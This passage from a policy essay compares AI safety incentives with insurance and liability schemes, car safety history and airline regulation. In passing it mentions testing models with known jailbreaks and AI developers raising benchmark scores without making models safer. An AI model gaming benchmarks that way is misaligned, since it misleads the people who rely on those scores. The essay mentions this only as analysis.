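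If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same comparison justifies giving up about 48 points of accuracy. But if outsiders bear 99% of that cost, an attack costs the company no more than an ordinary mistake. The company will then give up less than one point, which may be correct for its own accounts but badly wrong for society.

### What insurers cover now

Insurance could make a company pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents charges riskier customers more, inspects their precautions, and can refuse them coverage. The company then has a reason to become safer this year, even if any disaster is decades away.

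Shavell found that insured companies take the right amount of care when insurers can observe it, and generally too little when they can't. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion about compulsory insurance, and adds that such requirements may keep some companies with few assets out of a useful business.

Companies that could cause damage larger than their assets have little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have paid. For the $800 billion AI developer facing $5 trillion in damage, the share would be 84%.

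In 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as hallucinations and copyright violations, according to Trout. But insurers were adding more exclusions for AI. He considers the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe, because policies have low limits per claim and almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

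In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) describes start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo and his own employer, that are competing to fill some of the gaps. These start-ups mainly help AI companies reassure business customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced in January, and the harms in those lawsuits were far smaller than the catastrophes that experts fear.

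Insurance can be possible even when there have been few past accidents. Trout says that by the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one for every 20,000 years. But insurers can reduce their losses without making anybody safer. After some cyberattacks, they provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company attacked, so that the findings could not be used as evidence of negligence.

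Trout would like AI developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual could inspect the developers and pay for shared safety research. Large companies might prefer to insure themselves through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do. He objects that a subsidiary would not be independent enough to restrain its owner.

### Proposals for catastrophes

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors, who would receive high interest in ordinary years but lose some or all of their money if a defined AI disaster occurred. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that five large developers might each pay $10 million a year. At an annual price of 10% to 14% of the amount covered, their payments would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Developers with better independent safety ratings would pay less. However, an AI disaster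 would probably also lower the price of technology shares, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time.

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, other AI developers would pay the damages that a bankrupt developer could not. Riskier companies would owe a larger share. Each developer would have a reason to watch its competitors and share safety methods with them.

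*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee each time they train a large model, in return for protection against damages that no private insurer could cover. The fee would depend on risks that experts estimate in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the other experts had predicted.

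Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited how much American nuclear companies can owe after an accident and required them to buy insurance up to that limit. The public bears the risk of any larger loss. Nuclear operators also paid the government for additional protection. According to Trout, the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by training staff better or maintaining the plant more carefully.

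The table applies these arrangements to the invented $800 billion developer, which has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The $20 billion legal cap is also invented.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost to the developer of leaving the risk in place | Does it buy the $2 billion measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $0.8 billion | No |
| Compulsory insurance for the first $20 billion | About $0.82 billion | No |
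| Catastrophe bonds at $10 million a year | About $0.81 billion | No |
| Legal cap of $20 billion on liability | $0.02 billion | No |
| Liability shared by five developers worth $800 billion each | $0.8 billion, plus $3.2 billion for the other four | Only if the others press it or help to pay |
| Government fee equal to expected damage | $5 billion | Yes |

Compulsory insurance adds little here because the insurer expects to lose only $20 million a year, so it would be unlikely to insist on a $2 billion precaution. Trout's case for insurance is much stronger for accidents costing up to about $20 billion, where an insurer would bear most of the damage.

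The legal cap gives the weakest incentive, assuming the company keeps its customers after the accident. Weil opposes such a cap for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so the law does not have to rely on operators' fear of paying damages, but that nobody could write similar rules for AI.

The figure for shared liability is optimistic, because a $5 trillion disaster could destroy the value of all five companies. The government fee works only if it is based on an accurate estimate of the risk. If experts put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the fee falls to $0.5 billion and the developer again rejects the measure.

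### Damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to charge for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a dangerous drug trial. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

**0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion**

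Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The developer could probably pay $2 billion now, but no court could collect $1 trillion after the catastrophe.

This works only if dangerous systems cause smaller accidents first. If only one in ten systems with the same risk caused one, their developers would expect to pay $200 million each for creating a $2 billion risk, unless courts multiplied the damages by ten. Weil acknowledges that the approach fails if such accidents are unlikely. He also notes that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award large multiples of the actual harm, and the multiple in his example is 200. Trout adds that courts' estimates of the catastrophic risk would be very uncertain, and that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety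 research.

### Research money or liability

If the problem is that developers don't pay for the damage they risk, the obvious remedy is to make them pay, which a research grant doesn't do. Even if a grant-funded team invented the $2 billion-a-year measure and gave it away, the developer would still refuse to pay to run it.

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, says that liability alone would not produce enough safety research, although he wants it to be the main way of governing AI. Research is a public good, and even a developer liable for all the harm it caused would consider only what a project saved it, not what the project saved its competitors. Weil suggests prizes, public subsidies and private philanthropy for such work. He also thinks liability can do little about harms that victims cannot trace to one company, such as the effect of AI disinformation on an election.

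Grants can still help where liability is weak, if they make safety cheaper. Suppose further research cuts the yearly cost of the measure from $2 billion to $0.5 billion. The developer will then adopt it voluntarily, because it costs less than the $0.8 billion the developer expects to lose. Stronger liability and cheaper safety methods are partly substitutes, so a funder who doubts that governments will strengthen liability has more reason to fund research into cheaper methods.

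Research that measures catastrophic risk is harder to replace. Courts, insurers, bond investors and a government agency would all need an estimate of how likely a disaster is, and every estimate so far is very uncertain. A developer has little commercial reason to pay for evidence that would raise its own premiums or damages. Weil has encouraged technical safety researchers to develop better estimates, because juries would need them to set damages for near misses.

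Trout's indemnity scheme would use developers' fees to support research. Developers would choose projects to contribute to, and the government would add more when several of them backed the same project. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. The formula favours research useful to many companies, but it would give nothing to a project that none of them wanted, such as a study likely to show that all their models were more dangerous than they had claimed.

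## Cars: safety delivered by buyers, ratings and law

Most drivers never have a serious crash, so they seldom learn how well their car would have protected them. Carmakers have therefore long had trouble selling safety, just as AI developers have trouble selling reliability when their systems fail too rarely for buyers to notice. But governments have counted road deaths for decades, so we can compare how much buyers, crash-test ratings and laws each added to safety.

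### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

In September 1955 Ford began advertising its 1956 models as safer than its competitors' cars. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash, and buyers could pay extra for padding and lap belts. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget for safety, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation. By January Chevrolet was pulling ahead in sales, and Ford's managers went back to advertising style and speed.

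Ford's share of the market rose from 27.6% to 28.4% in 1956. Its factory sales fell by 25.5%, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. These figures don't support the conclusion many people in the industry drew, that "Safety doesn't sell". The phrase comes from a note on one of the advertisements at The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan.

The records also don't prove that safety helped. Ford had barely restyled its cars that year, while Chevrolet had restyled many of its cars, so Ford might or might not have lost ground without the campaign. Some Ford officials credited the campaign with about 200,000 extra sales, which would be 12% of the year's total, but Ronan gives no calculation for that number.

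Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence, because those buyers spent their own money. Ford reported that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, though another count in Ronan's history puts belts at 11.2%. Only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year, but it cost far more. Ford underestimated demand for belts and ran short of buckles, but at least six in seven buyers still did not order belts.

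Buyers who wanted seat belts could not tell good ones from bad. In 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing group, tested 39 brands. Two thirds failed minimum standards, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. The carmakers' trade association, which General Motors dominated, had opposed writing a common standard.

Outside money had paid for much of the science. Cornell University's crash-injury project, which the US armed forces sponsored, collected detailed reports from police and doctors. It found that being thrown out of a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, although most people believed it would save them. Ford and Chrysler then gave $600,000, half of the project's budget from 1955 to 1957. General Motors refused to contribute but could still read the results, which is a clear example of the public-good problem. The outside research changed what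 a company sold, because Cornell's findings had persuaded the Ford executives who pushed for the campaign.

Ronan blames Ford's retreat for 200,000 unnecessary deaths. He took Ford's estimate that belts in all vehicles would save 20,000 lives a year and multiplied it by a ten-year delay. But belts protect only people who wear them, and *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) reported that fewer than 20% of occupants did so even then, years after every new car had belts. If a fifth of occupants had worn them from 1956, the same calculation would give about 40,000 unnecessary deaths.

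### Four technologies before and after the law

| Technology | Who developed it | Spread before a US mandate | What the mandate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belt | Volvo, 1959 | Rare in American cars | A shoulder belt in every new car from 1968, but little use until states required people to wear it |
| Airbag | Independent inventors, then carmakers and suppliers, from the 1950s | Over half of new cars by 1992, partly because of an earlier rule | The remaining cars, by the 1998 models |
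| Electronic stability control | Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, 1995 | About 29% of 2006 models | At most the last 29% of cars, by the 2012 models |
| Automatic emergency braking | Carmakers and suppliers, 2000s | At least 95% of vehicles at each of 20 companies by the end of 2023 | Nothing yet, since the 2024 rule has not taken effect |

Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer who had worked on aircraft ejection seats, designed the modern **three-point belt**. A lap belt holds the hips but lets the upper body fold forward. Bohlin added a diagonal strap across the chest and joined both straps at one low point beside the seat, so a driver could fasten them with one hand. Volvo paid for the work, patented the design, and let other carmakers use it for free.

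A company can therefore produce a public good without a grant, but rivals were slow to adopt this one. American carmakers fitted shoulder belts widely only after a federal standard required them in the front outer seats from 1968, at first often as a strap separate from the lap belt. Free access to a method saves a company the licence fee but not the cost of fitting it to every car, which the company has little reason to pay if few customers ask. Volvo may also have given up less than it seems, since companies that didn't want the belt would have paid little for the patent.

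Even with the equipment rule, only about 11% of Americans wore a seat belt in 1980. The economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen had estimated that wearing a lap belt was worth about $10 a year to a driver, or one cent a trip for someone who makes a thousand trips a year. Belt use rose to around 60% by the mid-1990s, after nearly every state had made it compulsory, and reached 86% in 2012.

Buyers played a larger part with **airbags**. *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) studied how much consumers would pay for them and how carmakers responded. It found that buyers' willingness to pay grew as news of real crashes spread through the media and friends, and concluded that the market had in general worked efficiently. *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, in Invention & Technology, gives an example of the kind of crash story that spread. In March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons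 met head-on on a blind hilltop in Virginia at a combined 70 miles an hour. Both drivers walked away with minor injuries, although one was not wearing a belt.

Willingness to pay can be turned into a value for a life. If a buyer pays $700 for a device that lowers her own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, then

**value placed on one life = $700 ÷ (1/10,000) = $7 million**

Studies of car prices and of wages in dangerous jobs often estimate the value of a statistical life at between about $5 million and $12 million in 2010 dollars. So once car buyers understood the risk, they seem to have paid about as much for their own protection as it was worth to them in other settings.

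A rule already in force weakens the market explanation. From the 1987 models on, carmakers had to phase in either airbags or belts that closed automatically around the driver, which many drivers hated. Mannering and Winston's result is good evidence that buyers preferred airbags, but weaker evidence about how many they would have bought if the law had also allowed ordinary belts alone. General Motors had sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s.

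The airbag law also had a serious flaw. Its crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, so carmakers fitted bags that inflated with great force. Some of those bags killed children and short adults in minor crashes. The government then proposed a redesign to correct this failure, which its earlier rule had helped to cause. In response, the Mercatus Center (1998), a research group at George Mason University that is often critical of regulation, said that a good rule should correct a significant market failure and be likely to produce benefits greater than its costs.

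Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required it in 2007, carmakers were already planning to fit it to about 71% of their 2011 models. The rule therefore added it to at most 29% of that year's cars, unless the companies had planned to fit it because they expected a rule. The agency's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control* puts the number of lives saved at 896 in 2011, 1,949 in 2015, and more than 7,000 in total from 2011 to 2015. Most of those lives were saved by systems that carmakers would have fitted anyway, but the cars they would have left out may have been the cheapest ones, whose owners could least afford the option.

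### Automatic braking and the 2024 rule

**Automatic emergency braking** uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver doesn't. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all their American vehicles by 2022, though no law required it. They were a little late, but each had reached at least 95% by the end of 2023, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report.

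The promise was mainly to install the system, and a car could qualify by slowing by 10 miles an hour in a test at 25. The rule NHTSA issued in May 2024 is much stricter. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. It must also brake for a pedestrian at up to 45 miles an hour.

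NHTSA expected the rule to cost $354 million a year, save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries. Even if we ignore the injuries, that is about $1 million per life saved, far less than buyers have paid to protect themselves. But much of the benefit of braking for pedestrians goes to people who had no say in the purchase.

Buyers can also push carmakers to make cars less safe. Drivers notice at once if a car brakes hard for a shadow, but may never find out that it would have failed to stop for a pedestrian at night. Land Line reports in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* that truckers have complained of systems set off by overpass shadows and guardrails. A company that wanted to reduce complaints could make the automatic braking less sensitive, even if that made the car more dangerous.

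The carmakers' trade group sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology. The court put the case on hold that February. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called this "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

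If no car would meet the standard early, two more years of weaker systems would lead to about 720 more deaths over the lifetimes of those cars. If the industry is right that current systems can't meet the standard without braking erratically, the old deadline would also have had drawbacks. The dispute is partly about the state of the technology, so better research on detecting pedestrians at night would make the rule easier to meet. Shah made the same point to Critch about robustness research and regulation.

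### Counting the lives saved

NHTSA estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. The yearly number rose from 115 in 1960, when a few people used lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of the total, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

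The agency started with people who had died in crashes and used its estimates of how well each technology works to calculate how many more would have died without it. For one technology that lowers the risk of death in a crash by a fraction *e*, if *D* people died while using it, then

**lives saved = D × e / (1 − e)**

Suppose a seat belt lowers the risk of death in a crash by 45%, and 5,500 people died while wearing one. If everyone who wore a belt had gone without, 10,000 of them would have died, so the belts saved 4,500 lives.

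NHTSA's total of 613,501 lives saved includes those saved by equipment that companies installed before any standard required it, and by voluntary improvements such as devices that tighten a seat belt during a crash. The total therefore measures the effect of the technologies, not of regulation alone.

The calculation also treats the number of crashes as fixed, an assumption the economist Sam Peltzman had already disputed in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers who feel safer drive faster or pay less attention. If a belt halved the chance of dying in a crash but its wearers had twice as many crashes, the wearers would be no safer and pedestrians would be worse off. A count that ignored the belt's effect on the number of crashes would still show it saving lives.

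Peltzman fitted an equation to American road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol and the share of young drivers. He then used it to project deaths through 1972 and compared the projections with actual deaths after safety standards came in. Total deaths were about what the equation projected. Fewer occupants died than projected, but more pedestrians did, and he concluded that drivers had offset the gains. Seven years of national totals are weak evidence, though, because anything else that changed after 1965 could have affected them.

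Later economists had better comparisons. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that made belt use compulsory in different years. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant sign that belted drivers endangered others. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering came closer to Peltzman's view in 2006. They followed individual drivers and found that cautious people were more likely to buy airbags and antilock brakes, but that neither feature significantly affected collisions or injuries.

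The long decline in deaths makes full offsetting unlikely. According to the Safety+Health article *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives*, the fatality rate for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, although better technology was only one of several causes. Partial offsetting is plausible, and it could also happen with AI. A lawyer whose research tool seldom invents cases may stop checking its citations and miss an invented one.

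### How crash tests made safety visible

In the late 1970s NHTSA began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 miles an hour and publishing the results. The legal standard used 30 miles an hour, and because energy rises with the square of speed, the published test involved about 36% more energy. Sensors in the dummies measured the forces on the head, chest and legs, and from 1993 the agency converted the readings into a rating of one to five stars. Buyers could then compare two cars in seconds, without waiting for injury data from real crashes.

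The crash test works because it stages a rare event. Testers need only one car and one wall to see what happens to the driver in a crash, whereas finding out how often the car crashes takes millions of miles of driving. AI testers can do something similar, for example by attacking a model with known jailbreaks, but only when they already know which failure to stage.

Carmakers "covet" five-star ratings, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. Ratings can also show that cars can be made safer than carmakers claim. When Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, published its first results in 1997, carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars, then the maximum, for protecting its occupants, but Volvo's S40 did so a few months later.

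But carmakers design for safety tests as well as for the road. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all done well on the driver's side, and only one earned a good result. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side the institute tested and left the other weaker, much as an AI developer can raise a benchmark score without making the whole model safer.

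Testers also have to keep raising the standard, because a rating that nearly every car passes no longer helps buyers choose. In 2024 NHTSA decided to add four technologies to its ratings, including blind-spot warning and automatic braking for pedestrians. Carmakers objected that they had too little time and that very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings. They also pointed out that NHTSA had not published its pedestrian test procedures. The agency postponed the changes by one model year (Federal Register, 2025).

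### Driverless cars

The AI system is the product in a driverless taxi, and its errors can injure people who never chose to ride in one. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days and recalled 950 cars. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Press reports put the settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million, and federal penalties added about $2 million. The company's own losses were far larger than any damages,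 although General Motors also blamed the cost of running the business and growing competition for its decision to end funding.

Fear of such a collapse should make a robotaxi company careful, but the threat came mainly from a regulator that could suspend permits. Riders could not have learned what the software did after the impact unless somebody released the video.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published more about its crashes than most AI developers have about their failures. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo chose the comparison, but others can check part of it because NHTSA requires operators to report crashes. Even zero deaths over that distance would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who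 would be expected to cause about 0.6 at the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

A self-driving car can be safe on average and still make errors that a human driver would rarely make. Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company issued two more recalls in November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles.

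One of them concerned closed freeway lanes. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the recall filings, says Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a closed construction area on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways in the rest of the country while it worked on a fix.

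The other recall followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car detected the officer's signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car drove on as if the signal no longer applied. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

Waymo has had more lasting trouble with school buses. In 2025 it recalled its cars because some had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights, and it updated the whole fleet by that November. A year later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update worked, since most of the incidents happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A passenger in a hurry has no reason to complain when the car fails to wait for a bus, so the children crossing the road, who are the ones in danger, depend on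 a regulator to notice.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo still claims its cars greatly reduce injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers. That claim can be true even if the school-bus repair failed, because an average over millions of miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, where Waymo has a strong commercial reason to do well.

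### Why AI is harder to regulate than cars

Car crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so NHTSA could see the benefit of stability control within a few years of requiring it. An agency trying to prevent an AI disaster that might happen once in fifty years would have no comparable data to check its rules against. It would have to rely on near misses and staged tests, and might not learn for decades whether it had chosen the right ones.

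Crashes are also easy to count, because a damaged car usually stays where it is until the police arrive and a death leaves a record. When a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, they may never connect the advice with the illness that follows, and nobody files a report. Even the car figures depend on a police reporting system that governments built and pay for, because no single carmaker would have had much reason to.

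The worst car crash is small compared with the catastrophes that worry AI researchers. The United States argued about seat belts for more than a decade before correcting its mistake. Many people died in the meantime, but the country never lost the ability to correct it. Cars also fail mostly one at a time, as when one driver falls asleep or one tyre bursts. But the two Waymo cars that hit the same truck ran the same software and made the same error. A popular AI model runs in millions of conversations at once, so a fault that a carmaker would discover through a few early crashes could appear everywhere on the same day.

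## Airlines and aircraft makers: safety under market pressure and regulation

Flying used to be far more dangerous, and decades of engineering made it safe. Some AI researchers expect AI to become safe in the same way. If they are right, and customers demand safe AI as passengers demand safe flights, outside funding for reliability research may add little.

### The jet-engine argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that airliners became extremely safe through decades of fine tuning and careful engineering, and that AI is in the same situation. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and filled it with a thousand people without testing it. TechSpot quotes him comparing questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets existed.

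LeCun's argument is more about engineers than customers, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he gives regulation some of the credit too. He also doesn't expect steady repairs to make today's language models reliable. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says developers can train a model on common questions, but there will always be a long tail of others that it answers with nonsense. He wants a different design, with built-in objectives that the system cannot violate.

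*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* replies to a similar claim by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote that the best practices of other engineering fields would be enough. According to the post, almost nobody in AI alignment has ever said, "We just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". An engine maker can specify the thrust an engine must produce and the size of bird it must survive, then test for both. It is much harder to specify how a general-purpose AI should behave in every situation it might meet.

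A further objection is that engineers learned from crashes. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers had died in the process. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other, killing 56 people. A British government laboratory put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Other manufacturers could use its findings on metal fatigue.

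LeCun accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt people, as mistakes with aeroplanes have, but he doesn't think they will wipe out humanity. The comparison with aeroplanes depends on humanity surviving its mistakes. The Comet crashes killed dozens of people, but engineers could still investigate them and redesign the aircraft.

### How safe flying has become

In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding. The table combines figures from MIT News and New Mobility News' *MIT* (2024).

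| Period | One death for every | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

At the latest death rate, someone who took a flight every day would fly for about 37,500 years on average before dying in a crash. Risk is better measured per boarding than per mile because most accidents happen during take-off and landing, so a flight twice as long is not twice as dangerous.

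One year's death toll can be a misleading measure of airline safety. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, notes that accidents killed only seven of the four billion people who flew on scheduled flights in 2017. The following year, one crash killed 189. In 2025, the two worst crashes, in Washington and Ahmedabad, killed 289 of about five billion passengers. Those crashes alone amount to a death risk of 1 in 17 million, so 2025 was probably not far from the average for 2018 to 2022.

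According to New Mobility News, Barnett attributes the long improvement in flight safety mainly to technology, such as collision-warning systems. That explains how flying became safer, but not who had a reason to develop and install the technology.

### Do markets punish unsafe airlines?

Insurance pays most of the direct costs of a crash, but an airline cannot insure itself against losing passengers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tested whether that threat is serious by comparing demand for U.S. airlines after crashes with the demand they would otherwise have expected. Before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes, crashes had little or no effect on demand. After 1978, they found weak signs of an effect. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts the total loss at 10 to 15% of one month's traffic,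 though fare cuts after a crash might have hidden some of the damage.

Shareholders lost money too, but not much. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) reports that an airline's market value fell by an average of $4.5 million after a crash. If that figure is in mid-1980s prices, it is about $9 million in 2010 dollars. Studies of car buyers and dangerous jobs suggest that a single life is worth roughly that much, and a crash can kill more than a hundred people.

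An average over all crashes may hide a stronger response to the airline's own mistakes. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) separated crashes that were the airline's fault from those that weren't. Share prices fell significantly only after crashes that were the airline's fault, which suggests that investors expect blame to cost an airline money. Part of that cost is higher insurance premiums, so the fall in share price doesn't measure only how passengers respond. It also doesn't show whether the penalty is large enough to make airlines take as much care as they should.

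Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that the stock market penalty for accidents improves safety. They found that airline share prices moved sharply after accidents but attributed this to short-term trading.

Aircraft makers seem to have more to lose than airlines. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that a manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after a fatal crash that cast doubt on the aircraft's structure. Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for all of the loss.

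Passengers respond weakly even though they care about safety. Savage cites a survey in which people dreaded commercial aviation more than any of 29 other risks, including handguns and motorcycles. But crashes are too rare for passengers to compare ordinary airlines, and there is no official safety rating like the crash-test stars for cars. Passengers may avoid an airline with a notorious record, but most airlines don't advertise safety because it reminds people of crashes.

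### Profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked at whether airlines become less safe when they are short of money. She used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her model has the form

**expected accidents = departures × e^(a − 0.969m)**

where *m* is the previous year's operating profit as a fraction of revenue, and *a* stands for everything else in the model, such as the average length of flights and the year. Using the previous year's profit avoids counting losses that the accidents themselves caused.

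When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had about 7% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 15% fewer accidents to slightly more accidents.

An alternative explanation is that good managers are better at both making money and preventing accidents. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with itself in other years, and the estimated effect became larger and more precise. This makes it more likely that a shortage of money itself leads to accidents. A struggling airline might delay maintenance or hire less experienced pilots because doing so saves money immediately and may never cause a crash.

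The link appeared strongest at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at large ones. She suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, may have watched large airlines more closely. If so, their safety stayed steady partly because of inspectors. Large airlines may also have found it easier to borrow.

Later studies only partly agree. According to Savage, research on American airlines from 1980 to 2002 found much the same pattern, but a Canadian study found that small airlines with higher margins had more accidents. It also found fewer accidents at small airlines that spent more on maintenance, which fits Rose's explanation better.

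### The institutions beside the market

Moses and Savage attribute an airline's safety to its economic incentives, government surveillance, and shared infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. Even if passengers rewarded safety perfectly, an airline could lose an aircraft because a controller sent it into the path of another.

Certification requires a manufacturer to show that a design is safe before airlines can fly passengers in it. In the United States and Europe, a failure that would destroy a large airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that rate through flight testing alone would, by the rule of three, take three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers calculate the risk from parts whose failure rates they can measure.

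Jet engines show how the calculation works. Until 1985, American rules generally kept two-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine stopped. The FAA then extended the limit for aircraft with very reliable engines. To fly up to three hours from an airport, an aircraft type had to have no more than about one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. On an eight-hour flight with two such engines, the chance that one stops and the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is roughly

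**(2 × 8/50,000) × (3/50,000) ≈ 1 in 52 million**

The multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently, and bad fuel could stop both. For software, aviation standards require developers to follow strict procedures for writing and checking the code, rather than relying on a calculated failure rate.

The 1985 rule also gave manufacturers a commercial reason to improve their engines, because it let airlines cross oceans in cheaper two-engined aircraft. So in the history of jet engines, LeCun's own example, a regulator once made reliability worth more to customers.

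Manufacturers pay for their own certification tests. The FAA gets much of its money from ticket and fuel taxes and some from general taxation. Reason's *Insuring Aviation Safety* calls public spending on the FAA an insurance subsidy and favors having insurers set safety standards instead. But Moses and Savage point out that premiums usually depended on the whole industry's safety record rather than the individual airline's, so a careful airline saved little.

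The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which American taxpayers fund, conducts **independent investigations** of crashes. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but can't punish anyone or force a regulator to act. American law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of damages lawsuits. An airline investigating its own crash would have good reason to keep quiet about a fault that victims' lawyers could use.

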